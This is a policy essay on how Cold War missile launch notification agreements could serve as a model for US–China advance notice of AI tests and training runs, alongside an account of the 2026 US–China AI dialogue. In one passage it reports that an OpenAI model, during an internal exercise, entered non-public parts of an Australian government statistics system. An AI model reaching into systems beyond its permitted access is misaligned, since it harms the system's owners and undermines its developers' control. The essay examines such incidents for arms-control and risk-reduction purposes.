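# Advance notice of missile launches as a model for announcing AI tests

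## Why states announce missile tests, and what announcing an AI test would mean

Advance notice of a missile launch is a message from one state to another stating what will happen, when and where. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to send such messages in 1971, but only for certain launches. Since 1988 they, and later Russia in the Soviet Union's place, have had to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and can reach another continent, while a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a submarine at sea. Both can carry nuclear warheads, and both need occasional test flights because governments that rely on them want to know that they still work after decades in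 service.

In its first minutes, a missile test looks much like the start of an attack to other nuclear powers. Their early-warning systems use satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within a minute or so, and radars that track the missile once it climbs above their horizon. These instruments measure heat, speed and direction, but they can't show why a missile was launched or whether it carries a live warhead or test equipment. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile fired from nearby waters may need less than half that time. Before it lands, officers have to confirm the detection, work out where the missile is heading and reach the head of state, who then has a few minutes to decide whether to fire back.

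If those officers receive a message the day before, they know where the missile will be launched and which stretch of ocean it will land in, and they can compare the launch the satellites register with the message. The date and the impact area are examples of notice fields, the information a notice must contain. The trigger is the condition that requires a notice, such as the launch of a certain type of missile. Because weather and technical faults delay launches, a notice usually also has a validity window, a period after the stated date during which the sender may launch without sending another notice.

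The recipient doesn't need to trust the sender much, because its own satellites and radars show within minutes whether the launch matches the notice. An attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would also take hundreds of warheads, so nobody could pass it off as the single test in the notice. The sender may still test as often as before. Diplomats call this kind of arrangement a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between states without limiting their weapons.

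### Explaining an event and disclosing an activity

A notice can either explain an event that the other side will see anyway or disclose an activity that the other side would not otherwise know about. Missile launch notices are the first kind. The sender gives away little, because the recipient would have learned most of it from its own sensors half an hour after launch. Where states must announce every launch, an unannounced launch also serves as a warning.

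Disclosing an AI test is harder on both sides than announcing a missile launch. The sender gives up a secret, and the recipient may have no means of checking what it is told. If no statement comes, the recipient can't tell whether the other side has done nothing or has kept quiet. A disclosure can still be worth having, though for a different reason than a missile notice, because a government that hears about a rival's project from the rival has less to guess at.

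Artificial intelligence has no single event that corresponds to a launch. States could notify each other of at least three things: large training runs, military exercises and tests, and deployments. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Engineers usually measure its size in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs take more than 10^26. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either internally, within the developer or a government, or externally, with customers or the public.

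Unlike a missile launch, the start of a training run is not visible from a distance. A foreign government can photograph a data centre from orbit, but the photograph does not show what the computers inside are calculating. Notice of a training run would therefore mostly tell other states about something they could not observe themselves. Deployment is sometimes visible, since a public release can be seen on the day it happens, but internal use can go on for months without outsiders seeing it.

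An AI test most resembles a missile test when the model acts on computers outside the developer's own network. Elias Mercer describes one such episode in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the system had belonged to the Chinese government, the people defending it might have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines and had to guess what it meant, much like an officer watching an unexplained missile launch.

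### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China develop the most capable AI models, and a scheme of AI notices would achieve little without them. Their officials have discussed AI intermittently since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the delegations at that meeting were mismatched, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They trace the revival of the talks to April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing the following month.

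US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the talks left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry counted an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

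Agreement followed within the week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it. Beijing kept writing "AI", as in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A duty to report "SI incidents" would eventually need a definition of SI, even though the difference in terms looks cosmetic.

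The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the Chinese statement gave few details about it.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents with its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple'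 From China*, 2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not include these areas of work.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. By contrast, Washington and Moscow send missile notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed in 1987 to set up for exchanging arms control messages, and their agreements specify what triggers a message and what it contains. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, discussed the gaps in the AI channel in early October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). It called for a common definition of a major risk, and for rules on which events to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequence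 for a side that fails to report. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November.

Did the November exchange take place? Trump and Xi certainly discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The accounts of what they agreed do not quite match:

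- Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
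- The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It has nothing on military decisions and nothing on the incident channel.

All of this describes a conversation between two leaders. It remains unclear whether officials held a separate working session to settle thresholds or procedures. An opinion article of 24 November still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

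### Why an incident alert is not an advance notice

*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), by Gilad Abiri in Caixin (2026), points out that incident notification works only after something has gone wrong. Advance notice comes before an event and makes different demands on the sender.

A state that sends an advance notice is describing its own plans. It knows the date and place, and can tell without much difficulty whether the activity meets the trigger. Before sending an incident alert, a government first has to find out that something has happened, possibly from a private company reluctant to disclose it. Then it has to judge the event serious enough to report and admit it to a rival, perhaps with incomplete information. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have neither shared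 criteria for when an incident calls for notification nor a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

Advance notices also give officials on both sides practice in handling messages during quiet times, because planned activities recur. An incident line may go unused for years and then be needed in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, and regular notices would be one way to form it.

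However, no one can announce an accident in advance. If nobody at OpenAI meant its model to enter the Australian system, the company could at most have warned beforehand that an exercise was under way and might reach outside networks. States that want to guard against both surprises and misread plans need prompt notice of accidents as well as advance notice of tests, and the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union included both.

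The United States and China have so far agreed only on the alert. None of the public statements from September to November 2026 commits either government to tell the other about a training run, a military exercise or a deployment before it happens. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models before release comes closest, but it concerns methods, and two governments could compare methods without learning that a particular test was about to begin. Abiri proposes that the next round take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but that would put a duty on companies rather than require governments to notify each other.

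Some observers doubt that the dialogue should aim to create any obligations. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange technical practice regularly, without either making its conduct conditional on the other's. They think red lines and restrictions on releases might come eventually, once a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust. They are responding to people who hope for more, such as the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, who would like agreements that place some constraints on AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander's caution is consistent with Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails, which he expressed in September even as he agreed to the channel.

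Advance notice doesn't limit anyone's development, so the objection to arms control does not fully apply to it. But voluntary notice is much less valuable, because a missing notice is informative only if the sender had a duty to send one. The missile record suggests that states can accept such a duty before they trust each other. Washington and Moscow accepted theirs in 1971, months before they agreed on any limits to their long-range missiles. However, they were promising to explain launches that the other side's sensors could detect. Promising to disclose what the other side cannot see requires much more trust, and on that point MacCarthy and Schonander have the stronger case.

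## The 1971 duty to announce launches toward the other side

The oldest duty to announce missile launches comes from the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. Most of its nine short articles concern nuclear accidents, but Article 4, a single sentence, covers intentional launches. It requires each side to notify the other "in advance of any planned missile launches" that "will extend beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party" (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971).

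The clause was an American idea, which *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces to the preliminary Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Moscow pressed instead for safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon authorised his delegation to conclude the accident agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT, according to the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971). The American proposal already contained the limits on territory and direction, so Soviet bargaining does not explain why the duty is so narrow.

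### What Article 4 requires and what it leaves out

A notice is due only if the launch is planned, will leave the sender's national territory and will go toward the other party. Accidental launches fall under other parts of the agreement. Under Article 2, a country must immediately report an accident involving one of its nuclear weapons if the accident might end in a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Under Article 3, a country must tell the other side at once if its warning system picks up an unidentified object and the sighting could create a risk of nuclear war. An unannounced missile on an American radar screen could therefore have obliged Washington to notify Moscow, even if Moscow had not been obliged to announce the launch.

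Article 4 applies to "any" planned missile launch, with no minimum range and no distinction between land-based and sea-based missiles. In this respect it is broader than the agreements that followed it.

The article is much vaguer about the notice itself. It requires notice "in advance" but sets no minimum lead time, so on a literal reading a message sent five minutes before launch would do. It also doesn't specify what a notice must contain. A government could comply by announcing that it would soon fire a missile toward the other country, without giving the date or the impact area, and an officer watching for the launch would have almost nothing to compare it with. The article doesn't set how long a notice stays valid either, so if bad weather delayed a test by a week, it would be unclear whether the old notice still counted. Article 7 provides for consultations on carrying out the agreement,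 where the two governments could raise such questions, but the answers that bind them today come from the 1988 agreement.

Under Article 6, the parties send urgent messages that need prompt clarification mainly over the Direct Communications Link, the "hot line" they agreed to set up in 1963. For everything else they may choose any means, including ordinary diplomatic channels, depending on the urgency. A test planned weeks ahead is hardly urgent, so an embassy could deliver the notice. No particular office had the job of sending or receiving these messages until the 1987 agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers gave the centers that job.

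France and Britain signed similar accident agreements with the Soviet Union in 1976 and 1977. Alberque and colleagues point out that neither agreement requires the parties to announce missile launches.

### Three launches

Soviet and American test flights of the period show how the conditions work in practice. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* described two kinds of Soviet test in April 1969, two and a half years before the agreement. The Soviet Union had been flying a large ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-9, from the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan to an impact area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The missiles carried three re-entry vehicles, the parts that bring warheads back through the atmosphere. On 18 April the Soviets fired a similar missile from Tyuratam into the open Pacific.

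Article 4 requires no notice of the Kamchatka flight, because the Soviet Union launches the missile from its own territory and plans for it to land there. This exemption is awkward because the line from Tyuratam to Kamchatka, extended across the ocean, passes close to Hawaii. In its first minutes, a test on this route would therefore follow nearly the same course as an attack on Hawaii.

The Pacific flight does leave Soviet territory, so whether the duty applies depends on the flight's direction. A missile bound from Tyuratam for the test areas between Japan and Hawaii flies north-east across Siberia and out over the ocean, whereas one aimed at the American mainland would fly roughly north, over the Arctic. The Pacific course arguably leads toward "the other Party" if those words include Hawaii and the smaller American islands in the Pacific, but not if they mean only the mainland. In either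 case, the US Navy did not rely on being told. Four Soviet range ships had taken up positions in a large rectangle to observe the April test, and Laird reported that an American destroyer was inside the rectangle with them.

The agreement does not define "in the direction of", so whether it covers some American tests depends on the reading. A missile launched from the range near Santa Maria, California, to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands crosses thousands of kilometres of open sea. It flies almost due west, and if it kept going it would reach New Guinea rather than the Soviet Union. On the most natural reading, it does not go toward the other party and no notice is due. But Kwajalein is a few hundred kilometres closer to the nearest Soviet territory than the Californian coast is, so notice would be due if the phrase meant "ending up nearer to".

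These doubts matter to the recipient as much as to lawyers. In the first minutes after a launch from Tyuratam, American officers could not know whether the missile would stop at Kamchatka or go farther, and so whether Moscow had owed them a notice. An unannounced launch might be a breach, an attack or an ordinary domestic test, so although receiving a notice was reassuring, the officers could infer very little from its absence.

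### Warnings to ships and aircraft

The two governments partly closed this gap in May 1972 with an agreement meant for a different problem. In the late 1960s their warships had bumped into each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. To stop this, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit. It also requires notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to an account on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, an American research and policy group. A missile landing in international waters poses such a danger.

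The notice is a public warning to airmen and mariners that specifies an area of sea or airspace and when ships and aircraft should avoid it. The missile's direction does not determine whether a warning is required. The flights to the open Pacific and to Kwajalein both require one, because anyone in the impact area is at risk whichever country the missile is heading toward. The Kamchatka flight comes down on land inside the Soviet Union and requires no warning.

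However, such a warning need not name the hazard, according to an official commentary on the 1988 agreement, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. That is enough for a pilot, who only has to know where not to fly, but an officer at an early-warning centre wants to know that the hazard is a missile, where it will be launched from and how many there will be.

Soviet warnings from the 1970s show how much an announcement could leave out. The state news agency TASS had been publishing Pacific test areas since 1960, so the 1972 agreement required Moscow to do something it already did. In February 1974 TASS announced "launchings of carrier rockets" between 19 February and 10 March into an area about 2,000 miles east of Tokyo. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet Union to test missiles* reported that Western experts presumed these were tests of ICBMs with several separately targeted warheads. The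 warning was accurate about the place and dates, but its description of the rockets was of little help, because a carrier rocket normally puts satellites into orbit.

Foreign observers could still infer something about a test from the size of the danger zone. When TASS announced another series for 20 to 30 October 1974, the zone was 260 nautical miles across, 160 miles wider than the one before. NZPA-Reuter's *Russian test plan* noted that this was large enough for testing separately targeted warheads. Ships and aircraft were to keep out from noon to midnight local time each day. The NZ Press Association's *Soviet tests in Pacific* reported a 1975 warning that ran for almost four weeks, until 27 June, and covered a circle with a radius of 130 nautical miles, roughly the area of Cambodia. A captain could steer around that circle, but an American officer who saw a launch from Tyuratam in mid-June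 would have known only to expect some launch into that part of the ocean that month.

### The clause in SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty mainly limited missiles and bombers, but Article XVI contained a new rule requiring each side to notify the other "well in advance", case by case, before every planned ICBM launch. The rule exempted single launches from test ranges or ICBM deployment areas if the launching country did not plan for the missile to leave its national territory. The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, defines a multiple launch as one that puts two or more of a country's ICBMs in flight at the same time.

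This rule no longer depends on a missile's direction. It would have required notice of any ICBM that was going to leave the country, and of two or more ICBMs in the air together, even if all of them were to land at home. The second requirement makes sense for the recipient, because several missiles rising at once look more like the start of an attack than one does.

The rule still depended on whether a missile crossed the national border, and a single test to Kamchatka remained exempt. Article XVI was also narrower than Article 4 because it covered only ICBMs. Alberque and colleagues describe it as covering submarine-launched missiles too, but the text does not mention them, and the official commentary on the 1988 agreement confirms that SALT II had no provision for announcing their launch. The table applies all three rules to the flights already described and to two further cases.

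| Planned launch | 1971 agreement | 1972 agreement | SALT II |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ICBM, Tyuratam to Kamchatka | No notice | No warning | No notice |
| One ICBM, Tyuratam to the open Pacific | Depends on the meaning of "direction" | Public warning | Notice |
| One ICBM, California to Kwajalein | Probably no notice | Public warning | Notice |
| Two ICBMs in flight together, Tyuratam to Kamchatka | No notice | No warning | Notice |
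| One SLBM, fired into the open ocean | Depends on the meaning of "direction" | Public warning | No notice |

"Well in advance" is hardly more precise than "in advance". The treaty left procedures to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two countries had set up in 1972 to handle questions about their arms agreements. Both countries could still announce exempt launches voluntarily. Article XVI never became binding, because Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

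### A trigger for something without a trajectory

An AI system has no flight path, so anyone copying Article 4 would need substitutes for both the border and the direction. The border looks easier to replace, because a test in which a model acts on computers in another country has, in a recognisable sense, left national territory. But a literal border rule would cover a lot of routine work, since ordinary internet traffic constantly crosses borders and developers can rent computers abroad. It would also miss a training run entirely inside one domestic data centre. That run would be exempt, like the Kamchatka test, because it stays within national territory, although a rival government may care about it more than about most of what crosses the border.

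A rule for AI tests could replace the direction of a launch with the target of a test, requiring notice when a test would act on systems in the other country. It is hard to imagine a government announcing that it planned to act on those systems without permission. The rule would not cover unplanned intrusions, like the one into the Australian system, just as Article 4 does not cover accidental launches.

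Another rule could require notice whenever the other side might mistake the test for an attack, which was the worry behind the whole 1971 agreement. A country launching a missile can roughly judge that risk from a globe and the planned impact point. An AI developer would have to guess what the monitoring software on a foreign network would detect and how the people reading its alerts would interpret them. Two honest developers could easily reach different conclusions about the same test. Washington and Moscow eventually dropped both direction and borders and made the type of missile the trigger. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the size of a training run or the kind of test, which the developer can at least establish from its own records.

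## The 1988 agreement to announce every long-range ballistic missile launch

SALT II had made notice depend on whether a missile would cross the national border, rather than on its direction. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed dropping the border condition too. In a speech in Berlin that June, he promised the Soviet Union proposals on announcing launches, and on 22 November he said he had sent them. They included advance notice of every test launch of an ICBM, an SLBM or a land-based intermediate-range missile. Alberque and colleagues write that Moscow refused to consider such measures separately from a full arms treaty. The two countries were negotiating one at the time, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). But after December 1983 the Soviets would not schedule further rounds because of a dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and the proposal stalled along with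 the treaty.

Members of Congress had meanwhile been considering who should send and receive such messages. In November 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, the latter of whom had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy Secretary, proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. The centres would handle the notices required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements, exchange information in ordinary times and keep a reliable line open in a crisis. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to study the idea. On 15 September 1987 their governments agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

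Translators and arms control experts staff the centers, which now carry notices under most of the arms agreements between the two countries. The American center is part of the State Department. A bill in the House of Representatives would give it a basis in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Detaching launch notice from START

By the spring of 1988 the START negotiators had a joint draft in which the American and Soviet wording on launch notice was almost the same. The rest of the treaty was far from ready, and Reagan was about to visit Moscow. According to a White House statement of 31 May 1988 (Reagan Library 1988), the United States proposed taking the launch provision out of START and agreeing on it at once, at a meeting of foreign ministers in Geneva in mid-May. The American START negotiator then gave his Soviet counterpart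 a draft. On 29 May the Soviets accepted the idea and handed over a very similar draft of their own. The negotiators completed the text, and Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed it on 31 May.

The Soviet Union had now accepted a separate agreement, which it had rejected earlier in the decade. The White House said it made the proposal because the two drafts were similar, but it did not explain why the Soviet Union had changed its mind. It probably helped that the clause was already written and that the two governments needed something to sign at a summit without a START treaty.

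As a separate agreement, the clause took effect the day it was signed, whereas the two presidents did not sign START I until 1991 and it took effect only in December 1994. Launch notice also no longer depended on whether any treaty limiting weapons succeeded. The United States and China could likewise agree on notices for AI without first settling their larger disputes. But the 1988 negotiators could draw on years of shared drafting, and nothing comparable is publicly known to exist for AI.

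### What the agreement requires

The agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), has six short articles. Article I, which contains the central duty, requires each side to notify the other at least 24 hours before "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile", defined as an ICBM or an SLBM. The notice must give the planned date, launch area and impact area, and go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The 1971 agreement had not set a notice period, the contents of a notice or a channel for sending it.

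Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it states. The sender does not have to send another message if it cancels the launch or postpones it within those four days.

Article III allows the location of a submarine launch to be much vaguer than that of a launch from land. Notice of a land launch must indicate the area from which the missile will fly. For a submarine launch, the sender can name either a body of water, such as a sea or bay, or a quadrant of an ocean, which is a ninety-degree sector covering roughly a quarter of it. A quarter of the Pacific is larger than Africa. The rule is presumably looser because missile submarines survive by hiding. The other side's ships and aircraft have little idea where to wait before the launch, though satellites will then show where the missile left the water.

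The rules for the impact area are the same for both kinds of launch. The sender must give the coordinates of the area's corners, or of the centre of a circle with a stated radius, but it may make the area as large as it likes. This helps it conceal details of the test. In the 1970s, foreign observers had inferred from the size of a danger zone that the Soviets might be testing several warheads on one missile. A sender could abuse this freedom by declaring far more ocean than the test needs. But for tests over the high seas, the 1972 agreement also requires it to warn ships and aircraft, and closing so much water to traffic would cause complaints from its users.

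The remaining articles deal with how the agreement operates:

- Under Article IV the parties hold consultations, when both agree to, on questions of implementation and possible amendments.
- Article V leaves their obligations under other agreements untouched, so the 1971 duty still applies to missiles that the 1988 agreement does not cover.
- Article VI gives the agreement unlimited duration and lets either side end it on 12 months' written notice.

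The agreement provides for no inspections or penalties. To lawfully stop sending notices, a government would have to say so a year ahead and still give notice of every launch during that year.

### One test, four outcomes

Suppose the United States plans to launch a Minuteman III, its land-based ICBM, from California to Kwajalein on 10 March. It sends a notice on 8 March, more than the minimum 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the date, the launch area on the Californian coast and the coordinates of the impact area near the atoll. If 10 March counts as the first of the four days, the notice is valid through 13 March.

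| What happens | What the United States must send |
|---|---|
| The missile flies on 10 March | Nothing more |
| Bad weather delays the launch until 12 March | Nothing more |
| A faulty part delays the launch until 17 March | A new notice, at least 24 hours before the launch |
| The Air Force cancels the test | Nothing more |

A launch on 14 March would be a doubtful case, because "counting from" the launch date could mean starting on that date or the day after. A careful sender would issue a new notice. The agreement also does not specify whose calendar applies, although California is ten or eleven hours behind Moscow. The two governments may well have settled these points in unpublished consultations.

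If the launch window ends without a launch, Russian officers can't tell whether the Americans have cancelled the test or postponed it. They don't need to know, because any later launch requires a new message, and until one arrives they can go back to expecting no launch.

The four-day window is a compromise between the two sides' needs. A shorter window would force the sender to issue new notices whenever the weather was bad. A much longer one would repeat the problem with the 1975 Soviet warning, which ran for almost four weeks. The text does not prohibit a government from sending a fresh notice every few days so that one is always in force. The government would then comply with every article while telling the recipient almost nothing, but there is no public sign that either side has tried this.

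### Missile type as the trigger

The 1988 agreement requires notice based on the type of missile, rather than on where it is headed, as the 1971 agreement did. A country knows what type of missile it is launching, so it doesn't have to check the missile's direction or guess how the flight will look from abroad. The 1988 agreement also covers tests within a country's own territory, which the 1971 agreement exempted. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* gives this wider coverage as the purpose of the new agreement, because no earlier one covered all launches of strategic ballistic missiles.

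Russia most recently tested a large ICBM on 12 May 2026, when it fired a Sarmat, the planned replacement for its Soviet-era heavy missile, from Plesetsk in the north of the country. The missile reportedly hit its target on the Kura range, about 5,700 kilometres away, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Kura is on the Kamchatka peninsula, so the whole flight was within Russian territory and required notice under the 1988 agreement but not the 1971 one. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to an AFP report on Space War.

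Because the agreement requires notice even of domestic tests, an officer who sees an unannounced Russian ICBM launch on the screen knows that it is at least a breach of the agreement. The officer therefore has good reason to treat it as more serious than an announced launch.

Washington and Moscow gained this clarity by accepting a narrower scope than in 1971, because the 1988 agreement does not cover shorter-range land-based missiles. It also does not define "ICBM". American and Russian arms treaties have put the boundary at a range of 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides can disagree about whether a missile near that range is an ICBM.

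### The Oreshnik notice of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at a defence plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried no nuclear warhead. Pentagon deputy spokesperson Sabrina Singh said Russia had notified the United States shortly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels (Kyiv Independent). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the warning went out 30 minutes before launch (TASS, *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*).

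The agreement almost certainly did not require this notice. Peskov said that the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile and that Russia had no obligation to announce it. Singh also called it intermediate-range, but said it was based on the RS-26 Rubezh, an ICBM, according to Gulf Times' *Russia Informed US of Ballistic Missile Attack on Ukraine* (2024). Neither government argued, as one could, that a missile derived from an ICBM remains one if it can still fly more than 5,500 kilometres, however short its actual flight. The 1971 duty did not apply either, because a line from the launch range in southern Russia through Dnipro continues across southern Europe and the Atlantic toward Brazil.

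If the agreement had applied, the 30-minute notice would have broken it, because the agreement requires 24 hours. Alberque and colleagues mention the Oreshnik notice in their account of Russia's continued compliance, but it is better evidence that Russia found the channel useful even when it had no duty to use it. Russia wanted Washington to know that a large missile about to appear on American sensors was not the start of a nuclear attack.

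Peskov's explanations for the notice do not fit together well. On 22 November he said the Russian center operates automatically and had sent an automated warning. Two days later he still described the system as automatic but also called the warning "simply a responsible move" (TASS, *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*). Russia has fired many shorter-range ballistic missiles at Ukraine, apparently without such warnings, so someone probably decided to send this one.

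A full notice would have been awkward for Russia because it would have given Washington the date and the landing coordinates a day ahead, and Washington could have told Kyiv. Article I makes no exception for missiles fired in war, so on a literal reading Russia would have to give 24 hours' notice before striking a third country with a conventionally armed ICBM. Probably no government would do so. President Vladimir Putin called the Oreshnik strike a "test", according to Janes, but it was also an attack, and the agreement works best for launches that the country firing the missile has no reason to hide.

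Reagan's 1982 proposal included intermediate-range missiles such as the Oreshnik, which the 1988 agreement does not cover. By May 1988 there seemed little need to include them, because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed the previous December, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that kind. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) recounts, and Putin has said that Russia is developing more such missiles. Launches outside the 1988 agreement will therefore probably become more common. An AI agreement with a fixed trigger could develop a similar gap. If it required notice only above a certain number of FLOP, and developers later learned to build equally capable models with fewer, the rule would miss models its drafters had meant to include.

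### Why a date and two places are enough

The notice need not state the missile's model, the number of warheads it can carry, the purpose of the test or even the hour of launch. The recipient does not need these details because its own satellites and radars supply most of the information that matters to it, and its officers only have to decide whether a launch they detect is the one they expected.

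The main purpose of a day's notice is to give staff at the receiving center time to read the message and pass it to the people who watch for launches, some of whom will be on a later shift. The Oreshnik warning came only half an hour ahead, which left little time for delays.

START I also used launch notices to help each side record data from the other's missile tests. It required notice of the same launches, and of flights in which an ICBM or SLBM carried an object into the upper atmosphere or space. The sender had to name the type of missile and give the other side access to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. These cover its speed and acceleration and how each rocket stage, the guidance and the section that releases the warheads perform. The sender had to state the radio frequencies and type of signal it would use, so that the other side could record the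 broadcast. It also had to say whether it planned to encrypt the data or store them in a capsule on board instead of transmitting them, which the treaty allowed only in a few cases.

All of this helps analysts who have months to work out what a missile can do and whether it fits treaty limits, but it would not help an officer who has minutes to decide whether a launch is an attack. START I set such limits, and each side wanted to check that the other was keeping to them.

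These telemetry rules lapsed with START I on 5 December 2009. Alberque and colleagues write that its successor, the New START treaty of 2010, did not carry them over. New START had its own telemetry exchange, but the United States stopped providing data on its launches in June 2023 in retaliation for Russian violations of the treaty (Reuters, *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data*, 2023). New START has since expired, and no treaty now obliges either country to share flight data.

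The 1988 agreement is a discouraging precedent for AI. An equally short notice might give only the start date and location of a training run. The recipient would learn almost nothing about the model, because satellites can't supply the missing details. To be informative, the notice would have to describe the system itself, as telemetry described a missile. Washington and Moscow exchanged telemetry for years, but only under treaties that limited their weapons and gave them a reason to check compliance, and they stopped when those treaties failed.

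### The record since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not stop the notices. Two months later Russia tested a Sarmat ballistic missile, and Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that Moscow had properly notified Washington and that the test was "not a surprise", according to DW.

The agreement appeared to be at risk in 2023, after Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. On 29 March Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow had halted all exchanges of information under that treaty, including warnings of missile tests. The next day he clarified that Russia would keep announcing its tests under the 1988 agreement (Isachenkov, *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*). Russia could continue these notices after halting the New START exchanges because they had a separate legal basis.

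From 1 June 2023 the United States also withheld notifications due under New START, including those on the locations of its missiles and launchers, but it continued to announce launches. Two days later, Ryabkov said that both countries would keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement, which he thought would help them avoid dangerous escalation (TASS's *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023)).

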